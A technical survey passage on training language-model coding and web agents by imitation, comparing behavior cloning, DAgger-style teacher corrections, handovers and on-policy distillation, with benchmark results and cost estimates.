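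An agent that repeats itself can still complete its task. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated itself in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and still completed 14 of those 44. Success after repetition was less common on two other sets of tasks, at 3 of 64 and 7 of 51. A developer who stops every run at the first sign of a loop would therefore stop some runs that would have succeeded.

### Whether cloning is the cause

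Low recovery rates don't show that cloning made the agents bad at recovering. Most of the agents in these tests had also been trained in other ways, and GPT-4 Turbo in the *SWE-agent* experiments had not cloned a teacher's runs. States taken from failures also over-represent hard tasks and subtle errors, so even a perfectly trained agent would probably score lower on them than on ordinary tasks. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 are no longer the newest models, so their scores may understate what the best agents can now do.

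To isolate the effect of cloning, a developer would have to start from one base model and compare it before and after cloning on the same takeover states. A pool of failures from both versions would be fairer than failures from only one. Each state also needs an error-free counterpart, in which the agent takes over at the same point of the same task after a correct history. If $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the success rate from the correct histories and $S_{\text{err}}$ the rate from the erroneous ones, the cost of the error is

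$$G = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{err}}$$

and the question is whether $G$ is larger after cloning. Suppose the base model drops from 30% to 15% and the cloned model from 50% to 30%. The cloned model loses more points, 20 instead of 15, but keeps 60% of its success where the base model keeps half. Reporting both rates avoids having to choose one measure.

A third version of the model should train on the same number of tokens, but with some of the clean demonstrations replaced by teacher corrections in states the student reached. If those corrections reduce $G$ and an equal amount of extra clean data does not, the problem is probably that the clean demonstrations lack those states. If neither helps, the model may be too weak.

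Bu and colleagues' experiments contain part of this comparison. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed about 3% of their takeover cases on average. After training on 100,000 steps of human demonstrations, none of which reflected on an error, it completed 10.4%. Cloning therefore increased recovery in absolute terms, as it also did in an ablation by Hu and colleagues, perhaps because the model became better at using a computer in general. When Bu and colleagues instead used the same amount of data from agents' own runs, with a tenth of the steps reflecting on real errors, the model completed 22.1%. In this case, clean demonstrations taught much less recovery than a model of that size could learn.

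## Collecting teacher corrections in states the student reaches

A developer can cover the states missing from clean recordings by running the student, letting it make mistakes, and recording what the teacher does next. DAgger is the classic procedure for this, and researchers have adapted it to language-model agents in two main ways. In turn-by-turn mixing, either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acts on each turn, and the teacher always supplies the training target. In a handover, the student begins the run and the teacher finishes it.

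### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for controllers with simple actions, such as a steering angle. The loop has five steps:

1. Record the teacher on some tasks and train a first student on the recordings.
2. Run the current student. Optionally, let the teacher act instead on a random share β of the steps.
3. For every state the run visited, get the action the teacher would take there and store it as the label for that state.
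4. Add the new labels to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the combined data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best on validation runs.

In the yamllint example, step 3 might store a history that ends with `linter.py` open, paired with the teacher's command to open `config.py`. The student's command affects which state comes next but never becomes a training target.

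In round $i$ the acting policy is the mixture

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

The first round normally has $\beta_1 = 1$, so the teacher chooses every action. After that, a developer can set $\beta$ to zero at once or lower it gradually, for example by halving it each round. A gradual decline keeps a poor early student from filling the data with states that a better student would never reach. The theory requires the average of $\beta$ across rounds to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

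Ross and colleagues tried the loop on the kart-racing game in which cloning kept failing. Each round added one lap of driving, about 1,000 labeled images. The controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

Their experiment with Super Mario Bros. is closer to what happens with language agents. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never showed how to get away from one. Cloned players often got stuck against obstacles, while DAgger players eventually learned to free themselves. Halving β each round gave a slightly better average distance (3,030) than dropping it to zero at once (2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest this is because, without the teacher's help, Mario was stuck in one place in a lot of the data from early rounds. A coding agent that keeps rereading the same file would similarly fill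 a dataset with repeated states.

### When the guarantee beats cloning

A student's extra cost is at most $\mu T\varepsilon'$, where $\mu$ is the recoverability parameter and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the student's own states. DAgger's contribution is a way to make $\varepsilon'$ small. Ross and colleagues treat each round as a move in a repeated prediction game, in which the learner commits to a policy and then pays for its errors in the states that policy reaches. Retraining on all the data so far keeps the average error over many rounds close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the single policy that fits all $N$ rounds best. At least one student in the sequence must then do about that well in its own states, which gives

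$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The proof requires roughly $\mu T$ rounds if each round has unlimited runs, and on the order of $\mu^2T^2$ rounds if each has only a few. Ignoring constants, with $\mu = 1$ and $T = 50$ turns, that is 50 rounds in the first case and 2,500 in the second. The language-agent experiments below use between one and eight rounds.

If the teacher is deterministic and the student can represent it, Foster and colleagues give the guarantee as

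$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \lesssim \mu T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of student runs that the teacher has labeled throughout. The bounds for cloning have the same form with a different factor in front. In the table, $R$ is again the largest total penalty possible in a run.

| Method | Factor in front of log\|Π\|/n | 50 turns, penalty on every turn, μ = 1 | 50 turns, pass or fail, μ = 0.5 |
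|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis that counts errors | RT | 2,500 | 50 |
| Cloning with log loss | R | 50 | 1 |
| DAgger | μT | 50 | 25 |

DAgger has a better bound than the older analysis of cloning whenever $\mu$ is smaller than $R$. For its bound to beat that of cloning with log loss, $\mu T$ must be smaller than $R$. On a 50-turn pass-or-fail task, that would mean no single wrong action lowers the teacher's chance of success by more than two percentage points. DAgger also has an advantage when the student uses a separate policy for each turn, because its bound then no longer includes the factor $T$, but language models use the same weights on every turn.

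These are upper bounds, so they can't tell a developer which method will do better on a given task.

### What changes for language models

A language agent's action is often a paragraph of reasoning followed by a command, rather than a single number like a steering angle. To label a turn, the teacher has to read the entire history and write a full response. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that querying the teacher separately on every turn can mean reprocessing the whole history each time. Language models normally avoid this by storing intermediate results for earlier text in a key-value cache, so the amount of extra computation depends on whether the teacher's provider keeps that cache between queries.

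Unit tests also can't check a single teacher label. They grade the finished repository, so when the agent executes the student's command instead of the teacher's, they don't show whether the teacher's command would have led to a fix. Developers who usually train only on passing runs therefore can't filter individual labels the same way.

The student and teacher often use different system prompts and tool-call formats. Lauffer and colleagues rewrite the student's history in the teacher's format when the teacher takes over, then convert the finished run to the student's format for training. They don't tell the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns. Li and colleagues store every run in a neutral format and convert it to the format each model needs.

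DAgger also complicates training. In a cloned run, the teacher's response at turn 12 is both the target for that turn and part of the context for turn 13, so the student can train on the whole run in one pass. In DAgger, the teacher's response is still the target at turn 12, but the context at turn 13 contains what the student did instead, so the student can't train on the run in the same way. Lauffer and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid one-turn labels. Li and colleagues get around it by packing examples with a shared history into one sequence, with a mask that keeps the gradient the same as training on each example separately.

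### Turn-by-turn mixing

Li and colleagues' main method stays close to DAgger:

1. On each turn, the teacher writes a response to the history so far.
2. With probability β, the environment executes that response. Otherwise the student writes its own response and the environment executes that one.
3. Whoever acted, the teacher's response becomes the training target for the turn.
4. Runs that end without a valid code change are dropped, but runs that fail the tests stay in.
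5. After 512 tasks, the student trains for three epochs on the new batch, and the next round starts with the updated student.

Each update uses only the latest batch, whereas DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far. Over the five rounds, β is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the first round is ordinary teacher data and the student acts on only about 28% of turns overall.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model, and the training tasks came from SWE-Gym. Li and colleagues tested on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could build.

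| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Handover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing came first at both sizes, beating cloning by 4.4 points (about 20 tasks) for the 4B student and 6.4 points (about 30 tasks) for the 8B student. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about three points, so the 4B lead could be luck, but the 8B lead probably isn't. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, the order was similar, but at 4B mixing solved only 17 tasks and cloning 15.

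The comparison with cloning also has a confound. For the cloned student, the teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks once, and the student trained on the 684 runs that passed the tests. Mixing started from 2,560 runs and dropped only those without a valid code change. The teacher did a similar amount of work in both cases, but the mixed student probably trained on far more text, including text from failed runs, which can be useful training data. Cloning all 2,338 of the teacher's runs would be a fairer control. Mixing, handover and on-policy distillation all started from the same number of runs, so comparisons among those three don't have this problem.

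This version of DAgger may also miss much of the student's own behavior. Ross and colleagues prove that the mixture's distribution of states differs from the student's by at most $2T\beta$, where the largest possible difference is 2. For a 50-turn task, this bound is informative only if β is below 2%. At β = 0.6, the chance that the student acts on five given turns in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The data therefore consist mostly of short slips that the teacher quickly corrects, with almost nothing like the 29 turns that the student spent lost in yamllint.

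That may be enough if most failures begin with a single mistake. But *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) argues that keeping the teacher present throughout training creates a mismatch, because the student later has to work alone. Its method reduces the teacher's turns to zero by the end of training. Comparing floors of 0.6 and 0 in Li and colleagues' method would show whether this mismatch matters for coding agents.

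Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures of their 4B students. Repetitive loops accounted for 44.3% of unsubmitted runs after on-policy distillation, 30.5% after cloning and 22.7% after mixing. The trained students almost always submitted something, so these percentages cover only about seven, eleven and ten runs respectively, or roughly two to four loops per student, which is too few to show that mixing prevents loops. The error rates for submitted fixes are based on more than 300 runs per student. Syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3% of failed submissions after cloning and 15.9% after mixing. This difference is suggestive but still within about 1.5 standard errors.

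### Finishing the student's run

The idea of a handover goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. They were worried that DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. If a car drives off a cliff, for example, the teacher can do nothing useful and might just steer straight ahead. A student that drives off the cliff can then agree with the teacher throughout the fall.

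Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), takes costs into account. The student acts until a random moment and tries one action, and then the teacher finishes the task. The total cost from that moment becomes the label for the action, and the student learns to choose actions with low costs. The student doesn't learn to imitate the teacher's continuation, which is used only to score the action. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which this kind of feedback lets a student learn from a few runs, while learning from the teacher's actions alone takes arbitrarily many.

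AggreVaTe can fail when the teacher is much better than any student could be. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe road. AggreVaTe judges the choice of road by how well the teacher would do from there. The teacher can drive the narrow road, so the student learns to take it, even though the student will eventually fall off. A coding agent might similarly learn to start an ambitious rewrite that only its teacher could finish.

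Measuring an action's cost-to-go also takes many runs for language agents, because one passed or failed continuation is weak evidence about the action before it. Estimating a pass rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes up to 25 continuations from the same state. This is probably why later work on language agents keeps AggreVaTe's way of collecting runs but trains the student to imitate the teacher's continuation.

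Lauffer and colleagues call their version on-policy expert corrections:

1. Choose a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Run the student up to that turn. If it submits a fix earlier, discard the run.
3. Convert the history to the teacher's format and let the teacher finish the task.
4. Keep the run only if the final code passes the unit tests.
5. Remove runs with long repetitive loops.
6. Train the student on the teacher's turns, with its own turns in the context but masked from the loss.

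The tests can now check the teacher's work because the teacher finishes the task. The teacher also needs to process the student's history only once. But after the switch, the states increasingly depend on the teacher's choices, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

The main experiment used the same student and teacher as the yamllint run, a 32B model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lauffer and colleagues collected handovers on 2,308 SWE-smith tasks that the student hadn't trained on, and 62.3% of the attempts passed the tests. They then trained the student on different combinations of handovers and Claude's complete runs.

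| Additional training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handovers and 961 cloned runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handovers and 2,000 cloned runs | 40.0% |
| Handovers, without the loop filter | 36.4% |
| Handovers, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |

The model trained on the best mixture solved 20 more tasks than one trained on almost the same number of cloned runs alone. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on 961 handovers and 961 cloned runs solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 cloned runs. The differences are about 1.3 to 1.5 standard errors if the scores are independent, so neither is conclusive alone.

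The score also depends on the evaluation setup. When Lauffer and colleagues tested the published SWE-smith student themselves, they got 36.4% instead of the reported 40.2%. This difference is nearly as large as the benefit of handovers, so scores are comparable only if the same people ran the tests in the same way.

Training the 32B student on its own successful runs, without a teacher, severely lowered its score, even after filtering out runs that failed tests or contained loops. Visiting the right states evidently isn't enough if the student imitates its own actions in them.

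The student still got stuck in loops after training with handovers. About 12% of all runs were both unsubmitted and stuck in a loop before the additional training, compared with 9% after 3,000 cloned runs and 10% after the best mixture. These figures multiply the share of runs that were unsubmitted by the share of those that were stuck in a loop. The gain in solved tasks must have come from something other than a reduction in loops.

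Li and colleagues' handover arm scored 24.5% and 27.3%, above cloning and on-policy distillation but below turn-by-turn mixing. Unlike in Lauffer and colleagues' method, the teacher labels the student's turns as well as its own, the switch can come as late as turn 40, and runs don't have to pass the tests. Mixing led handover by only 12 or 13 tasks at each size, so it's too early to say which is better for coding agents.

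### Separating histories from actions

The methods in all these experiments differ in more than the states they cover. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison. The experiments varied which model wrote the history and which wrote the current action, and gave each student the same number of training examples. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student's starting model with written hints about how to solve the tasks, so a developer without access to a stronger model could use the same method.

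Training on teacher actions in student histories, as in DAgger, gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 settings (three models on four sets of tasks). The gain over teacher actions in teacher histories averaged about 2.1 points and ranged from −0.6 to 3.9. This probably estimates the effect of the states alone better than the larger gains in the coding experiments do. But the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text alone, and none of the tasks involved repairing a software repository.

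Gao and colleagues also found that 82.7% to 85.0% of the student histories in the training examples contained an earlier error that was still uncorrected, compared with 14.0% to 19.1% of the teacher histories. The teacher recognized a smaller share of the errors in student histories, but it dealt with the ones it recognized about as often as in teacher histories. Some labels in student states therefore continue from a mistake without mentioning it. A developer could read a sample of the labels to estimate how common this is.

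The benefit was clearest when students had to recover from errors. Gao and colleagues restarted their 14B students from the same 100 erroneous histories in each of three environments. The student trained with DAgger's combination corrected the most errors and finished the most tasks. The student trained only on teacher histories did much better from a clean start than the one trained entirely on student-written examples, but the two did about equally well from the erroneous histories.

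### When to switch and how long to continue

Lauffer and colleagues grouped their handovers by switch turn and trained separately on 372 from each group, with an equal number of cloned runs. The scores were 31% for switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later switching is better, but the highest and lowest scores differ by about eight tasks. The groups also contain different tasks, because a run can have a late switch only if the student is still working by then. Switching at random turns is a reasonable default because it covers a wide range of states.

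A more selective rule is for the teacher to intervene when the student seems to be in trouble. *DASH-OPD* (2026) gives the teacher control when a measure of disagreement crosses a threshold, or when the student has repeated an action or seen the same observation several turns in a row. It uses a separate threshold for returning control, and a minimum length for the teacher's part, so that control doesn't flip back and forth. This seems well suited to loops, but the repetition check should be kept because disagreement can be low inside a loop.

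The teacher also doesn't have to finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compared continuations of different lengths, all added to the same initial set of cloned runs. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, the benefit leveled off after two or three teacher turns. On ALFWorld, five turns worked better than one and nearly as well as a full continuation. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) also uses five-turn continuations, which start after five or ten student turns.

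Short continuations usually end before the tests can check them, so these results suggest that verification matters less than Lauffer and colleagues' argument implies. This may not hold in large repositories, where a wrong diagnosis can look convincing for many turns. A compromise is to let the teacher finish, run the tests, and train the student only on the teacher's first few turns. The developer still has to generate the full continuation but doesn't train on late states that the student would rarely reach.

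### Masking and loop filters

Without masking, the 32B student scored 31.8%, losing nearly all the benefit of the additional data. In a handover, the student's turns often contain the mistakes the teacher has to repair, so training on them reinforces the behavior the developer is trying to remove. In support of this explanation, a judge model attributed 40.8% of the original student's failed submissions to not following instructions. That share was 24.2% after training with masking and 47.0% after training without it. A 7B student scored 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, with or without masking.

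Turn-by-turn mixing doesn't need this kind of mask, because the teacher's response replaces the student's as the target on every turn.

Lauffer and colleagues' loop filter removes a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. It flagged only 3.63% of the runs in the 32B experiment, all of which had passed the tests, but keeping the flagged runs lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. In the 7B experiment, it flagged 8.46% of runs, and keeping them lowered the SWE-bench Lite score from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% the student scored without additional training.

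One possible reason a few loops do so much harm, even when the student's turns are masked, is that the teacher sometimes continues the loop. Claude's first two turns in the yamllint run did so, and they count as training targets. Lauffer and colleagues describe that run as part of their training data, but it contains more than 20 file reads in a row, so the stated rule should have removed it. Perhaps the filter applies only to the teacher's turns. A developer could try filtering on the teacher's turns alone and on all turns, and check which gives the better student.

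### Clean runs and repeated rounds

A handover at turn 15 contains no training targets for the first 14 turns. The student also needs to learn how to begin a task, which may be why Lauffer and colleagues got better results from mixing handovers with complete teacher runs than from using either alone. They didn't find a sharp optimum for the mixture. Increasing the cloned runs from 961 to 2,000, while keeping the same 961 handovers, led to only five more solved tasks. For the 7B student, they added 1,000 of Claude's original runs to keep training stable.

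Handovers also become outdated, because a student trained on them reaches different states and may no longer make the mistakes they correct. Lauffer and colleagues collected handovers from one version of the student and suggest repeating the process to fix this. Gao and colleagues collected new student data before each of eight rounds. Over time, fewer histories contained uncorrected errors, and the teacher recognized more of the errors that remained.

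They also found that starting with more teacher-written examples and leaving most of the fully student-written ones until later worked better than a constant mixture. This supports the idea behind a declining β, though it doesn't establish how fast β should fall.

A practical way to decide whether to collect another round of corrections is to run the newest student on held-out tasks and compare its failures with those the existing corrections address. If it mostly fails in new ways, another round is likely to help.

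### Teacher cost

The number of runs in the final dataset can be a misleading measure of cost, because the developer also pays for continuations that fail the tests. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* counts those continuations too. It notes that providers typically charge four to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and about a tenth of the input price for cached text.

Suppose the teacher takes over after a history of 40,000 tokens, writes 300 tokens per turn, and gets 1,000 tokens back from the environment each time. If an input token costs one unit and an output token five, the first teacher turn costs 41,500 units, nearly all of it for reading the history. The next four cost about 7,000 each because the history is now cached. The five turns average about 13,900 units each, a third of the price of a single correction. This is a good reason to let the teacher continue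 for several turns, unless the provider can keep the cache while the student acts.

With these costs included, training on short continuations outperformed the best cloned student on HotpotQA at 20% lower teacher cost. On a set of terminal tasks, the saving was 83%. By that point, extra cloned runs had brought little improvement, so the comparison favors corrections more than it would at the start of a project.

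Another way to save money is to correct only the runs the student fails. On HotpotQA, this gave about the same accuracy as correcting runs at random, with 30% lower teacher cost and 36% fewer training tokens. The student has to finish each run before the developer knows whether it failed, but a small student's turns are usually much cheaper than the teacher's.

### Checking that the teacher can help

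Before collecting thousands of corrections, a developer should check that the teacher can finish tasks from the student's states. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) includes such a test, in which the teacher takes over eight times from states where it and the student disagree most, and the measure is how often it completes the task. With every pair of models, the teacher could finish tasks from student states in the environments used, which were ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). In a coding environment, many failed takeovers could mean that the student's damage is hard to undo or that the tasks are too hard for the teacher.

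Teacher takeovers can also improve on-policy distillation, where the student otherwise trains on its own responses. *DTDD* (2026) compared training with and without takeovers in 13 settings. Takeovers generally helped more when the student would otherwise have remained much worse than its teacher. They failed in a version of WebShop where the student was already better than the teacher. A student with half a billion parameters had plenty of room to improve on ALFWorld but couldn't reliably learn the recoveries it was shown. In a coding task, too many takeovers left too little of the student's own behavior in the data.

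The teacher may also need instructions to produce useful corrections. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives a teacher an extra instruction when it takes over terminal tasks, then removes the instruction before training so that the student sees the same kind of context it will have when it works alone. A developer could use this approach to have the teacher check the student's earlier work before continuing. The student's turns stay masked, and only continuations that complete the task become training data.

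## Grading the student's own turns with the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation lets a teacher correct a student without writing anything. The student completes a run by itself, and the teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. Training makes the student less likely to write the tokens that the teacher gives a low probability. As in DAgger, the training states come from the student, but here the student also writes the text used for training.

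Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues set out the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024). Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) cites DAgger as an inspiration and describes a simple version of the method that later work on agents often starts from.

### One token at a time

The loop has four steps:

1. Run the student on some tasks and record the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
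2. Pass the transcripts through the teacher to get its probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. Update the student to write tokens with positive scores more often and tokens with negative scores less often, then return to step 1.

For a token $v$ that follows the text $c$, the score is

$$A(v) = \log\frac{\pi^*(v \mid c)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}$$

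The average score over the tokens the student might write is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising this average brings the student closer to the teacher.

Suppose the yamllint student has `linter.py` open and is about to write the name of the next file to read.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config` | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
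| `linter` | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| `tests` | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Weighted by the student's probabilities, the scores average −1.23, so the reverse KL is 1.23. If the student writes `linter`, the update makes that token less likely in this state and the other two more likely. This one sample doesn't show which alternative the teacher preferred. If the student writes `config` on another attempt, the positive score makes that token more likely. Over many attempts the updates average out correctly, but individual scores are noisy, with a standard deviation here of 1.61, larger than the magnitude of their average.

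A developer can remove much of this noise by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token, not only the one the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this because single-token scores often made training unstable. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a run in which the student wrote 9,000 tokens produces 1.35 billion teacher probabilities, which take up 2.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), instead of storing these, DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last layer and reconstructs the probabilities from it.

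Each score applies only to its own token. If opening `linter.py` wastes the next ten turns, those wasted turns don't lower the scores of the tokens that opened it. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting later scores toward earlier tokens and found no improvement.

### How it differs from DAgger

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the training text | Teacher | Student |
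| What the teacher provides | A new response on every turn | A probability for every token in the run |
| Can the teacher be a closed model that returns only text? | Yes | No |
| Can it teach an action the student never tries? | Yes | Hardly |

Scoring tokens is usually much faster than generating them. For a run of 30 responses with 300 tokens each, a DAgger teacher must generate 9,000 tokens one at a time, whereas a distillation teacher can score all the tokens in the finished transcript in parallel.

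The two methods also treat a bad line of reasoning differently. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, treats the question as arithmetic, and gets it wrong. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it is predictable from the reasoning before it.

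If a coding agent writes that the bug must be in `linter.py` and then opens that file, most of the penalty probably falls on the diagnosis rather than the command to open the file. A DAgger teacher writes its own full response, so it can make a different diagnosis and show which command follows from it.

### From math problems to released models

Thinking Machines Lab tested the method on math problems, without tools or an environment. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had already cloned responses to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME competition. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated from the cloning results to estimate that cloning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%.

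Developers now also use the method to merge several specialized models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* describes merging experts in different domains this way. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety, and the type of task determines which of them scores a run. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses four teachers, including one for long coding and cybersecurity tasks, and limits the size of each token's score. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists on-policy distillation as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fu, Huang and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also reported using it or a closely related method.

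These reports show that the method is practical for large models. They are weaker evidence that it prevents compounding errors, since the models also went through several other stages of training.

### The cold-start problem

On-policy distillation can reinforce a good action only if the student sometimes takes it. If the yamllint student gave `config` a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.30, it would write that token about once in 1,000 attempts. Using the full vocabulary doesn't solve this, because the push toward each token is still proportional to the student's probability for it.

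The usual solution is to clone the teacher first. Cloning raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, even if the student gave it a low probability. On-policy distillation can then shift probability among actions the student already has some chance of taking. *IQuest-Q1* and *Muse Glimmer 30B* both begin with supervised fine-tuning.

A student doesn't need to succeed at whole tasks before on-policy distillation starts. In Zhou and colleagues' TurnOPD experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter student initially completed no ALFWorld tasks, and ordinary on-policy distillation raised its success rate to 83.0%. The student must already have been able to write sensible individual actions, but not to combine them into a successful run.

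### When scores stop being useful

On-policy distillation can also fail when runs have many turns. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. After ordinary on-policy distillation, a 1.7B student had an average success rate of 0.17%. In small students like this one, divergence from the teacher rose during training while success on ALFWorld fell to nearly zero. A 4B student reached 27.6%, close to the teacher's 30.3%.

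Small students don't always collapse like this. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* also reports training a 1.7B Qwen3 student with a 30B teacher in the same three environments, where ordinary distillation raised average success from 6.6% to 16.1%. The collapse therefore probably depends on details of the training setup as well as the student's size.

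Results also differ on how the scores change during a run. Wang and colleagues found that divergence grew with the turn number. In the curriculum-guidance experiments, the teacher's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns the student's text a lower probability, also rose from turn to turn. In the TurnOPD experiments, however, reverse KL was highest in the first few turns.

These findings may be compatible. TurnOPD averages the divergence over tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues' initial values of about 1,000 look like sums over many tokens. Such sums grow with response length, and the small students' responses did get longer. Students can also fail in different ways. The teacher assigns lower and lower probabilities to incoherent text, while a repetitive loop becomes easy for it to predict.

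In both cases, the scores late in a bad run are a poor guide. If an agent has spent 20 turns rewriting the wrong file, the scores only reflect how the teacher would continue from there, and the teacher may not have a good continuation. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability. But in a loop, that behavior may be another repetition, so a student can have a low loss and still be stuck.

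### Lengthening runs gradually

TCOD (Temporal Curriculum On-Policy Distillation) limits how many turns the student takes early in training. In the forward version, the rollout stops after the student's first $k$ turns, which works because the teacher can score an unfinished run. In the main experiments, $k$ starts at 1 and grows by one every two updates, so the student first gets the full 30 turns after 58 of 250 updates.

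In the backward version, the student practices the end of the task first. The training program replays a successful teacher run until $k$ turns remain, then the student takes over. With a 12-turn recording, the student first does only the last turn, then the last two, and eventually all 12.

Wang and colleagues also used a teacher that had learned ALFWorld through reinforcement learning. A 3B student scored 32.1% after cloning this teacher, 65.7% after ordinary on-policy distillation, 77.9% with backward TCOD, and 81.4% with forward TCOD. With the general 30B teacher, both versions of TCOD raised the collapsed 1.7B student to an average of 18% to 19%, but improved the 4B student by at most 1.9 points. Training took nearly a third less time because the early runs were short.

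Other groups found much smaller benefits. In the curriculum-guidance experiments, TCOD raised the 1.7B student's average success from 16.1% to 17.5%. In the TurnOPD experiments, the forward version did worse than ordinary distillation on ALFWorld after 100 updates, scoring 80.1% versus 83.0% with a 1.7B student and 86.5% versus 91.8% with a 4B student. TCOD may therefore be most useful when ordinary distillation is failing.

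The forward version postpones the late turns in the hope that the student will make fewer early mistakes by the time it reaches them, but it doesn't repair any states. The backward version changes the states by replacing the student's history with a successful one, so at first the student mostly learns to finish runs that are already going well. It has to deal with its own early mistakes only once the replayed part becomes short.

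Wang and colleagues also report that students can outperform their teacher. They selected 121 ALFWorld tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts. The teacher solved 6.6% of them when tested again, while a 7B student trained with TCOD solved 20.7%. However, choosing tasks because the teacher failed them biases the comparison against the teacher, and a student trained with ordinary distillation also solved 13.2%.

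### Letting the teacher take some turns

Guided-OPD, the method in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, has the teacher act in place of the student on each turn with probability β, as in Li and colleagues' turn-by-turn mixing. β starts at 1 and falls to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the student acts alone.

The student's turns are trained with reverse KL, which discourages actions the teacher would rarely take. The teacher's turns use forward KL, which can teach the student an action it would almost never have tried and also helps with the cold-start problem.

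Because the environment executes the teacher's actions, Guided-OPD repairs the states themselves, and the student continues from a better position.

Average success rose from 11.3% to 15.0% for a 0.6B student, from 16.1% to 19.9% for a 1.7B student, and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4B student. The teacher scored 27.7%. With β held constant at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the 1.7B student scored 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, no better than without any teacher turns. Its partial-credit scores did improve, so it may have learned to do parts of the tasks well without learning to finish them alone. This is some evidence for reducing β to zero, which Li and colleagues did not do in their coding experiments.

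The gains are consistent, but some of the improvement could be random variation between training runs. The main experiments reduced β along a cosine curve, which changes slowly at both ends, and the 1.7B student scored 19.9%. With a straight-line reduction, it scored 17.0%. There is no obvious reason for such similar schedules to produce such different students.

### Choosing which turns count

A developer can also leave the student's runs as they are and change how much each turn contributes to the loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, a separate group from the one behind TurnOPD, have the teacher judge each turn after seeing the environment's reply:

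- an acceptable turn gets a weight of 0
- a doubtful turn gets 0.5
- a clearly harmful turn gets 1, as does any turn with an invalid action.

They multiply this weight by the teacher's average probability for its own favorite next token, which measures how certain the teacher is. A doubtful turn with a weight of 0.5 and a teacher average of 0.8 gets a new weight of 0.4. They then rescale the weights so that the overall loss stays about as large as before.

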